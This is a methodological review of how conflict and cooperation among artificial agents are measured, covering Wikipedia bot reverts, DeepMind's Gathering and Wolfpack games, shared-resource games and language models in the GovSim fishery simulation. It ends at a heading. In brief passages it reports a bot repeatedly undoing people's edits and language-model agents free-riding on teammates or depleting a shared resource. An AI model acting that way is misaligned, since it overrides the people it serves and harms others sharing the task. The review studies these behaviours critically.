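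In the case of CyberBot II, the two bots worked against each other even though their developers agreed about what both should do. The 396 reverts are evidence of real damage to articles, because references kept disappearing, but not of conflict between the developers. Some conflict also leaves no reverts to count, as when people argue over whether to approve a bot that never runs.

### How much of it was conflict

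For the broader of their two estimates, Geiger and Halfaker added together three groups of article reverts: those they had identified as fights, those with "revert" in the edit summary, and those that none of their patterns had classified. These made up 3.5% of bot-bot reverts in articles, so they concluded that no more than 4% were conflicts.

This is an upper limit only if none of the reverts in the other categories were conflicts. Redirect and link work made up 95.8% of the reverts, so if one in twenty of those was a conflict, the total would more than double. The share also varies between the languages pooled here. The same three groups add up to about 3% for English, 5% for Japanese and 6% for Spanish.

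For the narrower estimate, they looked only at reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and belonged to a pair with more than one revert on that page. (One sentence in the paper states the time limit backwards, but Geiger and Halfaker give it correctly in their code repository, where the file containing these reverts is called "possible_botfights".) There were 30,642 of them, or 5.5% of all bot-bot reverts in articles:

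| Type of revert | Number |
|---|---|
| Interlanguage links | 16,499 |
| Double redirects | 10,388 |
| Other work classed as routine | 748 |
| Identified fights | 1,732 |
| "Revert" in the edit summary | 313 |
| Not classified | 962 |

Geiger and Halfaker counted only the last three rows as possible conflict. These rows total 3,007 reverts, which gives their estimate of about 0.5%.

The time limit excluded few reverts. Of the 33,832 article reverts by pairs of bots with more than one revert on the page, 91% met it. Requiring repetition brings the share down to about 6%, and the time limit brings it to 5.5%. Nearly all of the remaining drop to 0.5% depends on treating redirect and link work as routine, even when the same two bots reverted each other repeatedly within months.

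For redirects, that judgment is well supported. The bots used the same code, and the records show the renamings by people that triggered them. The case is weaker for the link bots, whose reverts Geiger and Halfaker explain in a single paragraph, by analogy with redirects. Two bots with conflicting information about which French article matched an English one could change the link back and forth without any renaming, and their edit summaries might look just like those of bots doing routine updates. The first study had suggested something similar when it pointed to different naming conventions across languages.

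A direct test would be to draw a random sample from the 16,499 repeated link reverts and check whether someone had renamed the linked article before each one. If so, the bots were updating links to match people's decisions. If the link kept changing while the titles stayed the same, the bots were working from conflicting information. This would need people who read the languages involved, and Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge they had limited ability to investigate cases outside English.

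The narrow estimate's criteria also exclude known fights. Geiger and Halfaker identified 1.39% of bot-bot reverts in English articles as fights, or about 3,400, but only 1,722 of those met the criteria for time and repetition. The 3,400 English fights alone make up 0.6% of article reverts in all seven languages, which is more than the narrow estimate for all seven combined. The criteria may miss some fights because they involve only one revert per page. For example, Geiger and Halfaker's list of fights includes the mass reversal of unnecessary edits made by a bot that administrators had blocked, which could require a single revert on each of many pages.

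Even so, the main conclusion, that most reverts were not fights, holds up well. Adding all 30,642 repeated reverts to the broader estimate, and removing the overlap, gives about 8.4%. The conclusion would be wrong only if a large share of the one-off redirect and link repairs were hidden conflicts, and the cases that Geiger and Halfaker describe give little reason to expect that. But the 0.5% figure is far more precise than the evidence allows.

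The two authors also had a stake in Wikipedia. Each had taken part in it for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), published in June 2017 before the re-analysis came out, included Halfaker's critical review of the first study. Their experience let them explain reverts that would have baffled an outsider, but it may also have made them more inclined to see a familiar process as working well. They disclosed their roles and released their code and data, so other researchers can repeat the classification.

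### Why the two studies' figures differ

Tsvetkova and colleagues found that 46% of English bot pairs had reverts in both directions. Geiger and Halfaker found that about 93% of English article reverts were the only one between those two bots on that page. Both can be true because Tsvetkova and colleagues pooled a pair's reverts across all pages. If bot A reverts bot B once on each of 50 articles, and B reverts A once on each of 50 others, the first method gives a perfectly balanced exchange and the second gives 100 reverts that received no response. The second method is clearly better for determining whether bots fight over an article's content.

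The studies also cover different periods, and only the re-analysis, which runs to the end of 2016, includes the migration to Wikidata. On the English Wikipedia, 2013 alone contributed 41% of article reverts. A surge of approved removals increases the total number of reverts, which makes conflict look rarer. But even if none of the English fights happened in 2013, leaving out that year would raise their share only from 1.4% to about 2.3%.

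After Wikidata took over the links, bot-bot reverts in Chinese articles fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. In English they fell from 99,694 to 13,245, almost exactly their 2010 level. Link work had made up 89% of the reverts in Chinese but only about half of those in English, where bots continued to repair redirects. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict had ended with the move to Wikidata, but reverts seem to have risen and fallen with the amount of maintenance to be done.

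Geiger and Halfaker re-analysed seven of the first study's 13 languages, leaving out Hebrew, Hungarian, Arabic, Czech, Romanian and Persian. The first study's pattern was strongest in these six editions, where 68% to 77% of bot pairs fell into the two "balanced" groups, compared with 52% to 68% in the other seven. Arabic also had the highest rate of bot-bot reverts, at 1.1% of bots' edits. The same kinds of maintenance probably explain these figures, since the same link bots were active in all the editions, but Geiger and Halfaker did not test this.

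### What the original authors wrote later

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues largely accept the correction in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on groups that include both people and machines. Citing Geiger and Halfaker, they write that encounters between bots on Wikipedia "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict", and they attribute the reverts to routine maintenance or to conflicts between the bots' owners. They still say that bots revert each other more reciprocally than people do, so they keep the original observation but change its interpretation. Their two explanations don't quite cover every case, because CyberBot II was not doing routine maintenance when it deleted references, and its developer had no conflict with AnomieBOT's developer.

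Yasseri, who worked on both the first study and the review, returned to the subject that December in a draft handbook chapter, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024). The chapter stays much closer to the original interpretation. It attributes reverts between bots mainly to "differing guidelines and instructions" and says that some pairs reverted each other for years without anyone noticing. It doesn't cite Geiger and Halfaker, and it repeats the comparison between Portuguese and German bots without correcting for how much they edited.

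The chapter also gives a reason to doubt that bots were responding to each other. Yasseri reports that human editors tend to revert each other back sooner than they would if the timing of reverts were unrelated, which suggests that people respond to being reverted. According to the chapter, bots move through articles almost at random, and the chance of two bots with conflicting guidelines meeting determines how often they revert each other. If that is right, two bots may revert each other equally often without either responding to the other. The same comparison could test this for bots by checking whether a revert by one makes a revert by the other more likely soon afterwards.

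### A closer look at four bots

Newcomb and Mangane examined reverts on English Wikipedia from the first three weeks of January 2019 in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*. They were students on a research programme at the University of Minnesota in 2021. They chose four bots with many reverted edits and read random samples, typically of 10 or 20 edits. They included reverts by people, and counted a revert only if it came within 24 hours of the edit.

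They found no conflict between bots. Two of the four, AvicBot and CyberBot I, mostly reverted themselves while updating lists. A third, RonBot, had malfunctioned and put football players in the wrong category. RonBot later removed many of these entries itself, but more than 24 hours had passed, so the count did not include the repair. CyberBot I did have one dispute with people. It kept undoing their changes to a page until they moved the page to get around it.

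The study covered only four bots and had a 24-hour limit, so it provides little evidence about the slow reverts that had caused the original controversy. In Geiger and Halfaker's data, half of the reverts in English articles came after more than 138 days. The study's findings on AnomieBOT, the fourth bot, are more useful. When people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they were also undoing a person's edit 93% of the time. Typically, someone made a poor edit, AnomieBOT tidied its references, and another person then removed both edits.

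Such cases complicate any count of who reverted whom. In Newcomb and Mangane's data, 71% of reverts undid more than one edit, so a researcher has to decide which undone edit was the target. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose the earliest. Geiger and Halfaker believed they were following the same rule but chose the latest. Under the first rule, the person who made the poor edit counts as the one reverted, whereas under the second AnomieBOT does.

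## The Gathering game: firing a beam as a measure of aggression

Geiger and Halfaker had to work out from old records why each bot had made its edits, because Wikipedia wasn't built as an experiment. Researchers who design a game for artificial agents have more control, because they write the rules, set the rewards and can change one condition at a time. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this with a game called Gathering, and measured aggression by counting how often an agent fired a beam.

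Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth one point. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag a rival, removing it from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no points, so its only possible benefit is time alone with the apples.

The agents learned by trial and error. Each used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. At each of a game's 1,000 steps, an agent chose among eight actions: moving in one of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. Each agent saw only the area around it and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings.

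The beam-use rate is the number of times an agent fires, divided by the number of steps during which both agents are in the game. Leibo and colleagues called it "aggressiveness" and described it as a "proxy for the tendency to defect". They varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Agents fired most when apples were scarce and a tag removed the rival for a long time. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents did not learn to attack, since removing a rival would have gained them nothing. The differences appeared early in training, and any later changes in the rate were almost always increases.

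This is good evidence that the agents had learned what the beam was for. It doesn't yet show that every high count means defection.

### When firing the beam is defection

Gathering has no move labelled "defect", so Leibo and colleagues defined a sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in which whole policies count as cooperating or defecting.

To apply the definition, a researcher chooses a behaviour score, such as the beam-use rate, and two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold form the cooperative set, C, and those above the higher one form the defecting set, D. Cooperativeness is a matter of degree, so there is a gap between the thresholds. If they were 2% and 10%, a policy with a rate of 5% would belong to neither set.

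The researcher then has policies from the two sets play each other and averages their rewards. If V(C, D) is the expected total reward of a cooperative policy that meets a defecting one, the four payoffs are:

*R* = V(C, C), *S* = V(C, D), *T* = V(D, C), *P* = V(D, D)

Together they form an estimated payoff matrix, in which choosing a policy for the whole game counts as a single move. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting position, the payoffs meet the first three conditions below and at least one of the last two. The table applies these conditions to two invented sets of payoffs, starting with the prisoner's dilemma from earlier.

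| Condition | Meaning | *R*=3, *S*=0, *T*=4, *P*=1 | *R*=10, *S*=8, *T*=9, *P*=7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* > *P* | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | 3 > 1: yes | 10 > 7: yes |
| *R* > *S* | Mutual cooperation beats being exploited | 3 > 0: yes | 10 > 8: yes |
| 2*R* > *T* + *S* | Mutual cooperation beats taking turns to exploit | 6 > 4: yes | 20 > 17: yes |
| *T* > *R* | Greed: exploiting a cooperator pays | 4 > 3: yes | 9 > 10: no |
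| *P* > *S* | Fear: defecting protects against a defector | 1 > 0: yes | 7 > 8: no |

Suppose the policies in set D fire 100 beams per game in both cases. With the first payoffs, firing earns an agent one point more whatever the other does, so it is defection. With the second, firing lowers the agent's own reward by a point whatever the other does. It still harms a cooperative rival, whose reward falls from 10 to 8, but neither agent has a reason to do it. An agent that fires 100 beams under these payoffs has probably not learned the game properly.

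Leibo and colleagues estimated a payoff matrix for Gathering at each combination of apple growth and removal time. Only some of the matrices met the conditions for a social dilemma, and most of those were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent that tagged a peaceful rival could take all the apples. Fear was present because two agents that both fired tended to take turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fired did not get this time.

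The definition assumes that both players face the same payoffs. When agents are unequal, each player's own payoffs must meet the conditions, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) specifies.

A dilemma can also disappear without any change to the rules. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote and revised a program that controlled all ten agents in a version of Gathering, to raise the agents' average reward. Models that saw only the average reward after each attempt wrote elaborate combat routines, while models that also saw measures of outcomes such as equality wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the ten agents together collected 4.58 apples per step in the first case and 4.59 in the second.

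Counting beams would make the first group of programs look far more hostile. But *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) points out that in this kind of set-up, a single program controlling every agent faces a coordination problem instead of a dilemma. The program has no rival to exploit, and its combat routines are wasted effort.

### What else could raise the count

The beam-use rate includes shots that miss. An agent with poor aim has to fire more often than one with good aim to tag a rival equally often, so it will look more aggressive. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's public account of the research (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), describes scarcity as leading to more "tagging", but the paper counted beams fired.

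How often an agent fires also depends on its rival's skill. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improved agents' dodging more than their aim. If so, agents fired less because their targets had become harder to hit, and the lower rate is weak evidence that they had become more peaceful.

During training, some shots were random because each agent sometimes ignored what it had learned and picked an action at random. This exploration let it discover options it would otherwise never try. The chance of a random action fell from 100% at the start to 10%. Since firing was one of eight actions, the final level of exploration alone would produce a beam on 0.1 / 8 = 1.25% of steps, or about 12 beams in a full game. Leibo and colleagues do not report whether they switched exploration off before measuring beam use.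 If they left it on, random shots would make up more than half of a measured rate of 2%. But the rate of random shots would be the same with scarce and plentiful apples, so it can't by itself explain why scarcity led to more firing.

The effect of longer removals is less certain because of how the rate is calculated. As Leibo and colleagues describe it, the rate is the number of beams fired over a period divided by the time when both agents were present. Suppose an agent fires 12 beams at random in 1,000 steps. If its rival is present throughout, the rate is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%. If the rival is away for 800 of those steps, the rate is 12 / 200, or 6%. Longer removals could therefore raise the rate without any extra shots, unless the researchers also left out beams fired while the rival was away.

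One control would be to make a tag remove the rival for zero steps. Firing would then be useless, so any beams that trained agents still fired would be noise. Researchers could also record whether the rival was in the line of fire, to separate aimed shots from stray ones. Even an aimed shot need not harm the group. In a related game with a shared supply of apples, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents without a beam used the supply much less sustainably than agents with one.

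### Unwilling or unable

Leibo and colleagues also built Wolfpack, a game in which two agents play wolves that chase prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves within the radius at each capture, so it is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if both are always present.

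The wolves cooperated more by this measure when the bonus for a joint capture or the capture radius was larger. Only the effect of the bonus is clear evidence of a change in behaviour. The radius is part of the measure, so a wolf five squares away counts as a partner if the radius is six but not if it is four. A larger radius could therefore raise the average even if both wolves moved exactly as before.

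Agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering than agents with smaller ones, but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. If larger networks had made agents more aggressive in general, both forms of defection should have increased. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each behaviour is to learn, since the larger networks did more of the harder one in both games. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, which hardly depends on what the rival does. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

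A low beam count from a small network may therefore mean only that it never learned to aim. This explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues inferred the difficulty of each behaviour from the games and did not measure it separately. They also varied how much weight agents gave to future rewards, which looks more like a change in motive. Agents that gave future rewards more weight defected more in both games. In Gathering, this makes sense because the benefit of tagging a rival comes later, from the apples an agent collects while the rival is away. With the default setting, an apple 100 steps in the future was worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

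Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, test ability more directly. Their agents played a grid version of Stag Hunt, in which catching a stag together earned each agent 25 points, gathering a plant earned 2, and meeting the stag alone lost 1. The agents settled for plants in three of the eight versions, and the stag moved at random in all three. Payoffs estimated with Leibo and colleagues' method confirmed that these versions were dilemmas. In one of them, *R* was about 15.3, *S* 0.5, and *T* and *P* both about 2, so the only reason to defect was fear.

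The researchers then trained new agents without a reward for plants and restored it halfway through. These agents eventually earned far more than plants alone could provide, although the final game was the same as before. The first agents had missed a better way to play, which the same learning method could find with this help.

This doesn't rule out fear, since gathering plants is the best reply to a partner that also gathers plants. However, Yasir and colleagues also trained a single program to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. That program had no partner to distrust, yet it did badly in the same three versions. This suggests that hunting a randomly moving stag was hard to learn, and that a count of plants gathered would partly measure this difficulty.

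### How independent the payoff check is

The estimated payoffs are meant to provide separate evidence that firing the beam is defection. Leibo and colleagues took the cooperative policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting ones from environments with scarce apples and long removals, where they had found that agents generally fired more. They did not sort policies by their individual beam scores, although their definition suggests doing so.

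This procedure is not circular, because the researchers did not use the payoffs to sort the policies. The conditions could have failed, and at some settings they did. But the two groups may differ in more than their use of the beam. An agent trained where apples are scarce may have learned to reach them faster. When it meets an agent trained where apples are plentiful, it could collect more of them without firing the beam, and the difference would appear as greed in the matrix.

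Researchers could check this by replaying the matches with the defecting policies' beams disabled. If those policies lost their advantage, that would show the beam had produced it. Researchers could also take many policies trained in one environment and sort them by beam use, so that scarcity during training could not explain the difference between the groups. Until someone does this, the matrices are good evidence that the two groups of policies face a dilemma, but weaker evidence that firing causes it.

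### "Highly aggressive" AI

The phrase "highly aggressive" comes from the paper, where it refers to policies with a high beam-use rate, but the press used it to describe a temperament. ScienceAlert wrote that DeepMind's system chose such strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". The agents could not tell who was ahead, and each received a point for every apple it collected, however many its rival had.

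ScienceAlert also wrote that "sabotage, greed, and aggression" appeared only with more complex networks. The paper compared networks of two sizes and found that they fired at different rates. The article described Wolfpack but omitted that larger networks cooperated more in that game, which SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. Without that result, readers could easily conclude that more capable agents are more hostile.

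DeepMind's own account was more careful about this, but it described the trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational, self-interested decision-maker of economic theory. The paper made the narrower claim that the model covers only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit". A small network that never learns to use a profitable beam is also a poor model of a rational agent.

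Some commentators thought the experiment showed very little. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary for the technology publisher O'Reilly, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from it, since an agent will naturally fire if the game allows it and firing helps the agent win. REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, said that the results were fairly obvious from the games and that the system merely "optimises a function".

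Both are right that the beams are no evidence of malice. But the game allowed firing under every condition, so permission alone can't explain why the rate varied. The effect of network size was not obvious from the payoffs either, because both games can produce prisoner's dilemmas, yet the effect was opposite in the two games. REINS itself reversed the results, reporting that greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

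### Judging an action by what it gains

A different approach is to ask whether an action gave an agent an advantage over what it would have earned by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that does this while it plays. They first trained two policies, a cooperative one that maximises both players' combined reward and a selfish one that maximises only the player's own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with the action that the cooperative policy would have taken. If they differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times from each action and calculates:

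debit = partner's expected reward after the actual action − partner's expected reward after the cooperative action

The agent adds up these debits. When the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly long enough for the partner to lose more than it had gained, and then cooperates again. The threshold keeps small errors in the simulations from triggering punishment.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a game called Coins. A player earns a point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. They compared their agent with one called Grim, which judges actions directly. Grim turns selfish for good the first time its partner does anything that its own cooperative policy would not have done. The average scores were:

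| Pairing | Score per player |
|---|---|
| Two unconditional cooperators | 68 |
| Two agents that track debits | 63 |
| Two Grim agents | 2 |
| Two selfish agents | 2 |

An agent can take many harmless routes to a coin, but Grim treated any unexpected step as a betrayal. The agent that tracked debits ignored unexpected steps that gained its partner nothing. It could still defend itself, since a selfish partner earned 32 points against it while a cooperative partner earned 65.

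In Gathering, this method would give little weight to a stray beam, since firing into empty space gains nothing. It would also miss a deliberate first hit, because the simulations assume that the partner cooperates after the action in question, and one hit without a second removes nobody. The debit would appear only with the second hit. The method also measures the gain to the acting agent, not the harm to its victim, so shots that hurt both sides, as under the second set of payoffs above, would not count as defection.

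The method needs an accurate simulation of the game and an agreed standard of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich used the highest combined reward, which they consider natural for symmetric games but not for every situation. Hand-picked behaviour scores are easier to work with. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) compared agents that matched their partner's score on a chosen behaviour with agents that had to learn their own measure of "niceness". The agents that matched a chosen score began to reciprocate sooner. But one of the paper's games, about harvesting apples, had no clear measure of pro-social behaviour to choose, as the paper acknowledges.

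### How newer test suites check for a dilemma

Researchers now often test whether a game is a dilemma before they interpret behaviour in it. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used Schelling diagrams, which extend the payoff matrix to larger groups. Each diagram plots the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. Where the defector's line is higher, a player gets more reward by defecting. The game involves fear if this happens when few others cooperate, and greed if it happens when many do. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) checked four games in the same way.

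SocialJax trained agents on the whole group's reward to obtain cooperators, and on their own reward to obtain defectors. This defines the two groups by what they were trained to pursue, so the check doesn't depend on a behaviour score such as the beam-use rate. SocialJax also gave each game a separate score for cooperation, and acknowledged that one of them, the number of apples left on the map, stays high if agents pick no apples.

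The result of such a check still depends on how well the agents play. In SocialJax, Coins shows fear but no greed, and an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by acting selfishly. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their policies on the same two kinds of reward, but their version clearly shows greed, since a selfish player earned 109 points against a cooperator, compared with 68 for mutual cooperation. The two versions of the game may differ in ways that matter. But any coin was worth a point in the original rules, so the selfish agents in SocialJax may instead have been worse at collecting coins.

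In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-6-Luna, instead of specially trained policies to check whether two new games were dilemmas. They told some agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, and left all of them to work out how to play. Both games qualified as dilemmas. In one of them, OpenCleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. A selfish agent scored higher than a cooperator when the other four agents cooperated, but when nobody else did, an agent scored higher by cleaning.

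In the main OpenCleanup experiment, teams of five copies of the same model played five rounds, and fewer agents tended to do the cleaning as the rounds went on. Even though OpenCleanup was known to be a dilemma, this could mean either that some agents had begun to free-ride on the others' work or that the team had divided the labour. Guo and colleagues therefore also measured how much waste each team cleared in total. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 cleaned almost as much in the last round as in the second and kept up their earnings, which fits a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which fits free-riding.

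## Shared-resource games: over-harvesting and the several meanings of a tag

The agents in Gathering could not damage the supply of apples, which always grew back. Fish stocks and pastures can run out because they regrow only from what people leave behind. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues, introduces a game in which apples can run out in the same way. A tag still removes a rival, but it also gives the apples time to recover, which makes tags much harder to read as conflict.

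### A harvest that depends on what is left

In the commons game, twelve agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. The chance that a bare spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

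If agents strip a whole patch, it stays bare until the next game. An agent keeps the whole benefit of any apple it takes, but the slower regrowth hurts everyone. Each agent also has a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent loses points from a hit, although the shooter loses a little harvesting time.

The researchers defined four measures, because no single number could describe how the group was doing. With *N* agents, *T* steps and *R*ᵢ for the total reward of agent *i*, they are:

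- Efficiency: *U* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ / *T*, the reward that the whole group collects per step.
- Equality: *E* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ), which is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/*N* if one agent collects everything.
- Sustainability: *S* = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ / *N*, where *t*ᵢ is the average step at which agent *i* collects its rewards.
- Peace: *P* = (*NT* − *O*) / *T*, where *O* is the number of steps that agents spend out of the game after a tag, added up over all agents.

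Peace is the average number of agents in play. If twelve agents tag each other 100 times in a 1,000-step game, and each tag removes an agent for 25 steps, they lose 100 × 25 = 2,500 steps, and *P* is (12,000 − 2,500) / 1,000 = 9.5. Unlike with the beam-use rate, shots that miss don't affect it. But it depends on the length of the time-out, and with 50-step time-outs the same 100 tags would lower it to 7.

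A group can also score high on sustainability while harvesting very little. A group that harvests steadily to the end scores about 500, and one that strips the map by step 200 scores about 100, but a group that picked nothing until step 900 and then took one apple each would score 900.

### Peace falls while the apples recover

Untrained agents wandered and took whatever apples they bumped into. Over roughly the first 900 games, they learned to head for dense patches and to stop using the beam, which did not yet benefit them. Peace rose, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

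Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they had taken every apple by about step 500 of each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random. A single agent trained alone on a small map had learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could cope with regrowth. Sharing caused the over-harvesting, because an apple that one agent spared would go to another.

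After about 1,500 games, agents learned that tagging a rival let them take apples the rival would have taken. They first tagged rivals when apples were very scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose back to slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always in time-out, fewer were harvesting at any moment, and the stock of apples lasted the whole game.

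On peace alone, the group did well while it was destroying its food supply and badly after it stopped. Agents without a beam harvested much less sustainably, so tagging probably caused the recovery. Researchers could test whether the smaller number of harvesters was responsible by running the game without a beam and with nine or ten agents instead of twelve.

The agents learned to tag because it won them apples, and the recovery was a side effect. Pérolat and colleagues also compared the rewards of policies that tag and policies that don't. Late in training, tagging earned an agent more reward however many others did it, so every agent had a reason to tag. The group's average reward, however, was highest when seven agents refrained and the rest tagged. An extra tag could therefore help or harm the group, depending on how many agents were already tagging.

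### Tags that guard a territory

When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it kept to a small part of the map and drove the others out. It maintained a healthy stock there and collected more than the others did, while they depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walled regions, where all twelve could tag, a region with a single entrance was easy to defend, and the first agent to learn to do so could take most of the rewards for a long time. The equality measure reflects this kind of exclusion, but the peace measure does not distinguish it from fighting in the open.

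Guarding can even require cooperation. SocialJax, the test suite by Guo and colleagues, includes a version of the game in which each room of apples has two entrances, so two agents must defend it together. An agent that never fired would be failing its partner. In the two-player games used in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, and a hit from a beam triggers the payoff. Cooperators therefore have to fire too, and firing is not an attack.

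### Tags that punish

Agents can also use a beam to enforce a rule. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent is probably a free rider, one that lives off others' planting. Agents can zap each other with the beam either to punish free riders or to win berries.

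The researchers gave some groups a record of every zap. Each agent learned to predict which behaviour the others would punish, and received a bonus for zapping in line with its prediction and a penalty for zapping against it. These groups collected more reward than ordinary ones but zapped about as often. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, both reward and zaps increased. Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that the agents had gained by changing how they used zapping, which the total number of zaps could not show.

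They therefore calculated how likely others were to zap an agent of each colour when one was in range. Suppose agents have 1,000 chances to zap someone, 200 with a grey agent in range and 800 with a planter. If they zap grey agents 40 times and planters 60 times, planters receive most of the zaps. But they zap grey agents at 20% of opportunities and planters at only 7.5%, which fits punishment of free riders.

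It would also fit a fight over food. Grey agents have just eaten, so they tend to be near berries, and an agent competing for those berries would zap them too. A second comparison in the study, between agents that planted the group's main colour and agents that planted the runner-up, avoids much of this problem. Both had been working, so a higher rate for the second group suggests that agents were punished for planting the wrong colour. Such enforcement can also uphold a poor choice, as when some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished departures from them.

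*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) made punishment easier to identify by having the game mark offenders. Agents gathered 24 types of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later and cut the value of every berry eaten after that from 4 points to 1. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. An agent that hit another with the beam lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

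The marks let the researchers count hits on marked and unmarked agents separately. Hits on unmarked agents soon became rare. Hits on marked agents rose steeply, then fell at the same time as the number of taboo berries eaten. These separate counts suggest that agents first learned to enforce the taboo and then to obey it, whereas a single total might suggest that violence broke out and then died down.

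Other groups also had a "silly rule" against eating a harmless berry. They had twice as many taboo berries, but late in training they ate fewer of them than groups with one taboo, and they did not go back to hitting innocent agents. They also earned more in the middle of training, though not at the end. Köster and colleagues think the extra rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* likewise found that pointless rules help agents learn to enforce and comply in general. The game gave agents 15 points for hitting an offender, so they need not have cared about the rules, and "punishment" here describes the pattern and effect of the hits rather than a motive.

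To tell enforcement from aggression, researchers need to know whom agents hit and what happened just before:

| | Fighting over food | Guarding a territory | Punishing an offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hit | Whoever is closest to the food | Whoever enters | Whoever broke the rule |
| What comes before | A rival approaches food | A rival crosses the boundary | The offence, perhaps far from any food |
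| What would end it | More food | Rivals staying out | Compliance |

An experiment could further separate punishment from fighting over food by hiding the offenders' colour. Agents that punish could no longer single out offenders, while agents that fight over food would behave much as before.

### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives language models a similar problem in words. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery has collapsed and the run ends. Otherwise, the run lasts 12 months.

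A catch is sustainable if the stock is no smaller the next month. If the lake holds *h* tons and the group takes *x*, then 2(*h* − *x*) must be at least *h*, so *x* can be at most *h*/2. From a full lake the five agents can take 50 tons, or 10 each.

The researchers tested 15 models in the fishery and in two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o, the best of them, lasted 12 months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most models never lasted that long, and many emptied the lake in the first month.

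GovSim also has an over-usage score, the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainable level. The published formula compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group, but the results in a later replication make sense only if the limit is each agent's share of that threshold. In the replication, five agents each took 20 tons from a full lake and scored 100%.

A catch slightly over the limit counts the same as one that empties the lake, so the score is a poor guide to the damage. Llama-3-8B scored 20% but destroyed the resource in the first month of every run. Qwen-110B had the highest score in the main results, 47%, but its resource lasted 4.5 months on average and sometimes survived to the end of the run.

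### Greed or a wrong sum

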